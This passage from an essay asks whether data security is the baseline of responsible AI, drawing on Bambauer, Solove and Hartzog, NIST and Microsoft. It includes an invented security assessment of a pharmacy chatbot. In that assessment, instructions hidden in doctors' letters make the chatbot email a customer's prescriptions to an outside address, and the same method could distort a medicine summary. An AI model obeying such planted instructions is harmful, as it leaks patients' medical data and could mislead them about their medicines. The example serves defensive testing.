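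Sifted also notes that a week before the disclosure, Lovable had announced a partnership with the security firm Aikido to offer penetration tests of the apps its customers build. The service is useful, but testing a customer's app would not normally cover Lovable's own platform, where this flaw was.

### Assessing the pharmacy's chatbot

Suppose the pharmacy plans a new version of its chatbot that can read a customer's prescription record, accept letters from her doctors and email a summary of her medicines. An assessor has two weeks to decide whether it is ready. The findings below are invented.

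She begins with the data. The service will hold the chats, prescriptions and medical letters of 300,000 customers, linked to their names. She also discovers that whenever the app fails, it sends the full text of a message to a crash-reporting company, which nobody at the pharmacy had intended.

She then lists the people the chatbot has to be secure against: a stranger or curious customer with a browser, a thief with a supplier's credentials, an employee who looks up a neighbor, and a former partner who knows the customer well. She leaves out intelligence services and people who break into data centers because the pharmacy can do little about either. Management has to sign the list so that nobody later claims the assessment covered more than it did.

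To check customer separation, she runs the 480 automated checks, and two fail. A new feature that saves a conversation as a PDF lets other customers, and even visitors who haven't signed in, save anybody's conversation by changing a number. She also finds that someone can reset a customer's password by giving the customer's birth date and zip code, which a former husband knows.

Two suppliers need a closer look. The model provider receives questions without names or account numbers and keeps the questions for 30 days to detect abuse. Its contract forbids training on them. The company that sends appointment reminders needs only names, phone numbers and times, but its access key opens every customer's full record.

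To test the connected tools, her testers hide instructions in 300 sample letters. In two cases, the chatbot emails the customer's prescriptions to an address given in the letter. The developers offer a better filter, but she asks them instead to have the server block every recipient except the customer's own doctor and to make the customer confirm each email. A hidden instruction could still distort the summary, for example by making the chatbot leave out lithium, so the server will also attach a list of medicines copied directly from the database.

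Deleted chats disappear from the main database at once but remain in backups for 35 days. Finally, she runs an incident drill in which the reminder company's key has supposedly leaked. Staff need nine hours to cancel the key because the only engineer who knows how is on a plane. They restore the database from a backup in three hours without trouble.

| Finding | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PDF feature reveals other people's chats | Block release | Anyone with a browser can exploit it, and the harm is permanent |
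| Password reset uses birth date and zip code | Block release | The people most interested in her chats may know both |
| Reminder company's key opens every record | Block release | One stolen key would expose 300,000 people |
| Crash reports contain messages | Block release | The supplier doesn't need the text, and removing it is easy |
| Chatbot can email any address | Block release | Hidden instructions have already caused it to send out prescriptions |
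| Canceling a stolen key takes nine hours | Block release | A thief could copy the whole database in that time |
| Hidden text may distort a summary, after the email fix | Accept and monitor | Only her doctor receives it, with a correct list of medicines |
| Provider keeps questions for 30 days | Accept and monitor | Names are removed and the contract limits use, but some texts may still identify people |
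| Deleted chats stay in backups for 35 days | Accept and monitor | The pharmacy needs backups, few people can open them, and it tells customers about the delay |
| Chatbot may be offline for an evening | Accept and monitor | The page gives the phone number of an on-call pharmacist |

The reviewer blocks a release if a likely attacker could cause serious or permanent harm with little money or effort and nothing else would stop the attack. She accepts a risk if the harm is small or reversible, or if another protection limits it. Comparing costs can help with cases in between.

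The assessor's most debatable decision is to let the provider store text for 30 days. Some questions may identify a customer even without her name, so a stricter assessor would insist on a contract under which the provider stores nothing, which would be better if the pharmacy can get one. The assessor accepts 30 days because the provider's contract bars other uses of the text and old text is deleted fairly soon, but she would not accept five years.

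For each accepted risk, the pharmacy names a person to watch it and sets a date to reconsider the decision. It reviews the provider's storage again when the contract is due for renewal, and the testers try their hidden instructions again whenever the model changes. The pharmacy adds a fictitious customer to the database. Nobody has a reason to open her record outside a test, so any other attempt sets off an alarm.

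After the developers fix the six blocking problems, the assessor reruns all 480 checks, the letter test and the drill, because a repair can break something that worked before. She would also have to reassess the tools if the pharmacy later let the chatbot order refills, because a hidden instruction could then change which medicine the customer receives.

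## Is data security the baseline of responsible AI?

People who call data security the baseline of responsible AI could mean any of three things:

- Security is necessary. An AI product can't protect anyone's privacy without it.
- Security comes first. A company should deal with it before its other duties.
- Security matters most. It should win when it conflicts with something else.

Security could be necessary for responsible AI, and come first, without mattering most. A surgeon washes her hands before she operates because the operation would be dangerous if she didn't, but that doesn't make washing her hands more important than knowing where to cut.

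### Bambauer's argument

A pharmacy's promise not to tell insurers that a customer takes lithium does little for her if any insurer can read its database online. Bambauer (2013) builds a general argument on this point in *Privacy versus security*. He treats privacy as a set of value judgments about who should be able to see and change information, and security as whatever carries those judgments out, including physical things such as the lock on a file room. A patient may want only her doctor's staff to read her file, but if the cleaners have a key, they can read it too.

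Security also limits which decisions about who may see what can be carried out. Bambauer notes that if one password opens a whole medical record, a dermatologist who needs to know about a patient's sunscreen use can also see the patient's antidepressants. The pharmacy in the assessment had this problem with its reminder company, whose key opened every customer's full record.

His main example is Acxiom, a data broker with information on more than half a billion consumers, which exposed sensitive data three times. In February 2003 it gave a defense contractor the Social Security numbers of people who had flown on JetBlue. The contractor put one of the numbers in a slide presentation, and that passenger's information soon became public.

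The other two exposures, in 2002 and 2003, were hacks of records on millions of people. Acxiom did not notice either one. A sheriff in Cincinnati found compact discs full of its records while searching the home of a systems administrator, who had captured the files during unencrypted transfers. The FBI found a second group of hackers while investigating the first case.

Bambauer thinks the law should treat the disclosure and the hacks differently, though both outraged privacy advocates. Acxiom chose to make the disclosure, and people can argue about whether it was right. The contractor may have had a good use for the data, while the passengers had an interest in keeping it from strangers, and a court would have to weigh these interests. It wouldn't have to do so for the hacks, because neither Acxiom nor the people in its files wanted them. Bambauer writes that "incompetence is worse than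 malice" and thinks the law should punish security failures more readily and more heavily than privacy failures, because security failures serve no competing moral claim and leave everyone worse off.

### Readier penalties and heavier ones

The stronger half of this argument is the case for penalizing security failures more readily. A judge doesn't need a theory of privacy to condemn a pharmacy for leaving its database open, since the pharmacy itself never meant strangers to read it.

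Heavier penalties for security failures are harder to defend. Suppose one pharmacy forgets to set an access rule and corrects the mistake within an hour of a warning, while another sells a life insurer a list of customers who probably have bipolar disorder. The second pharmacy acted on purpose, made money and will presumably do it again next year. Bambauer could answer that the sale at least benefits somebody, but the insurer's profit from learning about people's illnesses is a poor reason for leniency.

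Weak security also does not always leave everyone worse off, since the company saves money until hackers break in. In the earlier spending example, the pharmacy minimized its own costs by spending a third of what would have been best for it and its customers together. This incentive to underspend is a good reason to penalize weak security, though a different one from Bambauer's.

The view that security failures involve no competing moral claims is hard to defend when security itself burdens people. Henry (2015), in *Information Privacy and Data Security*, argued that the aims of security can be indifferent or even opposed to privacy. Monitoring chats for intruders and misuse is an obvious example. Security can also restrict access. If the pharmacy makes it very hard to reset a password, it keeps a former husband out of a customer's account, but it also locks out an elderly customer who has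 lost her phone and needs to check her dose. Both customers have a real interest in how the reset works.

Bambauer could reply that how much to monitor, and whom to risk locking out, are value judgments and so belong to privacy, while a security failure occurs only when the system doesn't carry out what somebody decided. This would preserve the premise, but it would reclassify much of security teams' daily work as privacy. His argument works best for failures like the missing database rule, where the fix requires almost no resources and takes nothing away from anyone.

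It can also be hard to tell a privacy failure from a security failure. In 2018 *The Guardian* reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from 50 million Facebook profiles through an outside app. One Facebook executive called it "unequivocally not a data breach", because users had chosen to share their data with apps. But the apps also collected data about users' friends, and according to the FTC, Facebook didn't screen developers before giving them access. Facebook's decision to let apps in was a privacy choice about who should have the data, but its failure to enforce the conditions of that access looks more like a security failure.

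In *Breached!* (2022), Solove and Hartzog use the Cambridge Analytica case to warn against separating privacy and security too rigidly. They say the law often punishes security violations more heavily than privacy violations, which gives companies a reason to describe an incident as a privacy problem. Bambauer argued in 2013 that the law punished security flaws too rarely and privacy flaws too readily. These views are partly compatible, since a penalty can be both heavy and rare. Privacy violations can also bring heavy penalties, as the FTC's $5 billion fine against Facebook shows. The distinction is still useful for working out what went wrong, but it is a bad basis for setting the fine, because people whose data went to Cambridge Analytica were in much the same position as people whose data a hacker had copied.

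### Privacy with nothing to secure

At least some privacy doesn't require security. Solove and Hartzog write, "Data that doesn't exist can't be compromised." If a pharmacy never asks for a customer's home address, nobody can steal it from the pharmacy, however weak its passwords are.

This exception is narrow because the chatbot can do without the customer's address, but it can't answer her question without reading the word "lithium". Someone also has to check that data the pharmacy decided not to collect isn't collected anyway, as happened when the pharmacy's app sent whole messages to a crash-reporting company. And a model may infer a fact the customer never gave it.

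If a small model on the customer's phone answers her question and nothing leaves the device, the question stays private even if the pharmacy's server security is terrible. But her privacy now depends on the phone's security, which includes its lock, the operating system keeping other apps away from the conversation, and the next update not sending the text somewhere. Under Bambauer's definition, even keeping the phone in her pocket counts as security, since it physically controls who can get at the data.

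Moving the data to customers' phones changes who has to protect it and from whom. A thief who wants 300,000 customers' questions would have to attack each phone, unless he could tamper with the app. A former husband who knows a customer's passcode needs only that customer's phone, and a server that asked for a second proof of identity might have been safer against him.

People also get privacy from other people's manners. At a pharmacy counter, the customers in line stand back a little and try not to listen. Bambauer points out that anyone can violate a norm, whereas security takes some skill to defeat. The number of people in a position to listen matters as well. If each of *N* people independently has a probability *q* of looking, the chance that nobody looks is

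(1 − *q*)^*N*.

If five people are in line and each has a 1 percent chance of being nosy, she has privacy about 95 percent of the time. If the conversation is instead in an open database that a million people could find, and each has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being nosy, the chance that nobody looks is about 0.005 percent. These figures are invented, but good manners clearly don't protect data on the internet.

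An open database may go unnoticed for months. The customer's message is then still private in the sense that no stranger has read it, but only by luck. This suggests qualifying the claim that security is necessary. A person can have privacy on a particular day without security, but once a product holds her data where strangers could reach it, she can't count on that privacy unless something keeps them out.

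### What to do first

Bambauer's definition counts against doing security first. If security means enforcing decisions about access, someone has to make those decisions before anyone can build it. The two-line database rule that lets each customer read only her own messages already contains a judgment about who should see what.

Solove and Hartzog go further, arguing that good security is almost impossible without good privacy practice, because privacy rules determine how much data there is to steal. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the federal government's personnel records, found that intruders had taken background checks on people who had applied for sensitive jobs. OPM held almost 21.5 million such records, with details of drug use, debts and psychological problems, and some of its data went back decades. One stolen database also covered 1.8 million spouses,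 children and other relatives. The intruders also took 5.6 million fingerprint records.

According to a former privacy official whom Solove and Hartzog quote, OPM didn't have even a basic inventory of its servers and databases. Without one, it's hard to protect them all. OPM had gathered the information to protect national security by identifying employees an enemy might blackmail, but in doing so it had put much of what a blackmailer would need in one place.

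A defender of security could reply that OPM's auditors had told it to require a second proof of identity at login, which would probably have prevented the breach. No amount of tidying would have reduced the records to zero either, since the government does need to check the people it trusts with secrets. Both sides are right about OPM, as a simple formula shows:

expected harm = chance of a breach × number of people in the data × average harm to each.

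Security mainly reduces the chance of a breach, while deleting data reduces the number of people affected or the harm to each. Halving any of these three halves the expected loss. In the earlier example, the pharmacy's 300,000 customers faced an expected loss of $600,000 a year. The pharmacy could halve that by spending another $200,000 a year on security, or by deleting the records of 150,000 people who stopped using the service years ago. Deleting the records is cheaper, if the law allows it.

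Deleting data also helps where backups don't. Tested backups used to remove most of the threat from ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays. Criminals responded by copying the files first and threatening to publish them. By the end of 2020, about 20 groups ran websites for publishing stolen files. A hospital with perfect backups can restore its patients' records in a day, but the criminals can still publish the copies they took.

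But even a sensible choice to delete data protects users only if the company carries it out, which takes security or at least the same care. Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, charged users $19 to remove all their information and then kept it for a year. In 2015 hackers broke in and posted millions of users' records online. Marriages ended, and some people killed themselves.

Some security also requires no earlier decision about privacy. A developer can use row-level security to block everyone before deciding who should read what. A sensible order would be to block all access, decide what the product needs to collect and who may see it, allow only that access, and then test it before the first real customer arrives. Security comes first here only in that everything starts out locked. Developers should decide whether to collect a piece of data before they try to protect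 it, because they may not need to collect it at all.

### What matters most

The US government's best-known guidance on trustworthy AI treats validity and reliability as the base, not security. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics: validity and reliability, safety, security, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy protection, and fairness. Its diagram shows validity and reliability as the base for the others, and accountability and transparency as a vertical box beside them because they relate to all the rest. Security and privacy are among the five in the middle.

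"Valid" means that objective evidence shows the system does its intended job, and "reliable" means that it keeps doing that job under the expected conditions. It makes sense for NIST to start there, because a chatbot that tells the lithium customer she can take ibuprofen is dangerous even if no stranger ever reads her question.

Defenders of security can reasonably reply that nobody can rely on a chatbot's answers if an outsider can edit the leaflets it uses, so validity depends partly on security. Security also depends on reliability, since an access rule that doesn't work reliably gives little protection. NIST calls validity and reliability "a necessary condition of trustworthiness", which leaves room for other necessary conditions. NIST's diagram therefore doesn't refute the claim that security is necessary, but it does count against treating security as the only foundation.

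NIST says that the importance of each characteristic varies with the setting, and it doesn't rank validity first either. It also says that organizations will have to make trade-offs and that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. On that view, a company should worry most about whichever characteristic is currently weakest. That would be security for a hastily built app with an open database, and probably forecast accuracy for a weather chatbot with no accounts.

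NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is still the published version, though it carries a notice that a revision is in progress. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. That instruction doesn't require NIST to change what is at the base of the diagram.

Security also can't matter most in every case, because a well-guarded system can still use people's data illegitimately. NIST says that managing cybersecurity risk is not sufficient for privacy. The pharmacy that sells its list to an insurer may guard the list very well, partly because theft would lower the list's value and make the sale less profitable. The customer still needs security, since she would be even worse off if the list were also stolen, but that is no reason to rank security above the decision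 to sell.

### How governments and Microsoft rank security

Government cybersecurity agencies mostly claim that security is necessary for responsible AI, and they do so in strong terms. In guidelines for developers, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) calls cyber security "a necessary precondition" for the safety, resilience, privacy, fairness, efficacy and reliability of AI systems. Taken literally, this is too strong, at least for fairness. A hiring model on a badly protected server can treat applicants fairly as long as nobody tampers with it. As with privacy, security lets people count on the model staying fair.

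*A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, similarly describes cyber security as "an essential precondition for the safety of AI systems" and as necessary for privacy and reliability. The government's five principles for regulating AI combine security with safety and robustness in a single principle. This is consistent with calling security a precondition, which doesn't rank it above the other principles.

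Microsoft has made the bolder claims. After a US government review board reported on a cyberattack the previous summer, its chief executive, Nadella (2024), told employees in *Prioritizing security above all else* that security "comes first when designing any product or service", and that if they faced a trade-off between security and another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security." He also tied part of senior leaders' pay to progress on security.

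This is hard to fault as an instruction to engineers under pressure to ship. Nadella mentions sacrificing new features and support for old systems, which are what tempt a company to skip a security check. He doesn't discuss a trade-off with customers' privacy. An engineer who applied the rule to that trade-off would keep the full text of every chat for years in case it helped to catch an intruder, and nothing in the memo rules that out.

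Microsoft's documents on responsible AI rank things differently. The *2026 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists "privacy and security" as one of six principles. In its diagram, Microsoft calls transparency and accountability the "foundational principles" that support the other four. *Protecting the data of our commercial and public sector customers* describes Microsoft's approach to responsible AI as "built on a foundation of privacy". Some of the difference between these documents and the memo, which puts security above all else, is just the way companies write. But the memo was also about running Microsoft after a damaging attack, and a company can reasonably put security at the top of this year's work without believing that it is the most important part of responsible AI.

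There is some danger in treating data security as all of responsible AI rather than its baseline. Solove and Hartzog cite interviews by law professor Ari Waldman with people who work on privacy and security inside companies. He found that some companies treated the two as the same thing and then worked only on security. Others gave privacy a small budget in the compliance department, put their money into fixing security flaws, and told customers that their privacy was well protected. A company that believes security is its whole duty can make this mistake sincerely.

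### Security as a minimum

DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* uses the word more modestly. It speaks of "baseline security requirements", meaning a minimum that developers and their suppliers should meet. In this sense a baseline is something like a pass mark, and an excellent score elsewhere doesn't make up for missing it. The version of the claim that holds up best is of this kind:

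If an AI product will hold personal data that outsiders could reach, its makers should decide which data it needs and who may see it. They should then test whether the system enforces those decisions against the attackers they can expect, and keep real people's data out until it does. This applies even if the product has a better model, a lower price or a generous privacy policy.

This position keeps what is right in Bambauer's argument, since a decision about access is worth little until something enforces it. It also accommodates Solove and Hartzog's point, because the makers have to protect only the data that remains after they delete what they don't need. It allows for other minimum requirements too. The pharmacy's chatbot must give correct information about ibuprofen, and the pharmacy should not sell the list even if it has passed every security test.

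The hardest cases for a rule like this are emergencies. After an earthquake, a relief agency might want to release a chatbot that tells people where to find clean water, and people could die during a week of security testing. The agency should probably release the chatbot the same day. But the chatbot doesn't need anyone's name to give directions to a water truck, so the agency could leave out accounts and chat histories and have very little left to protect.
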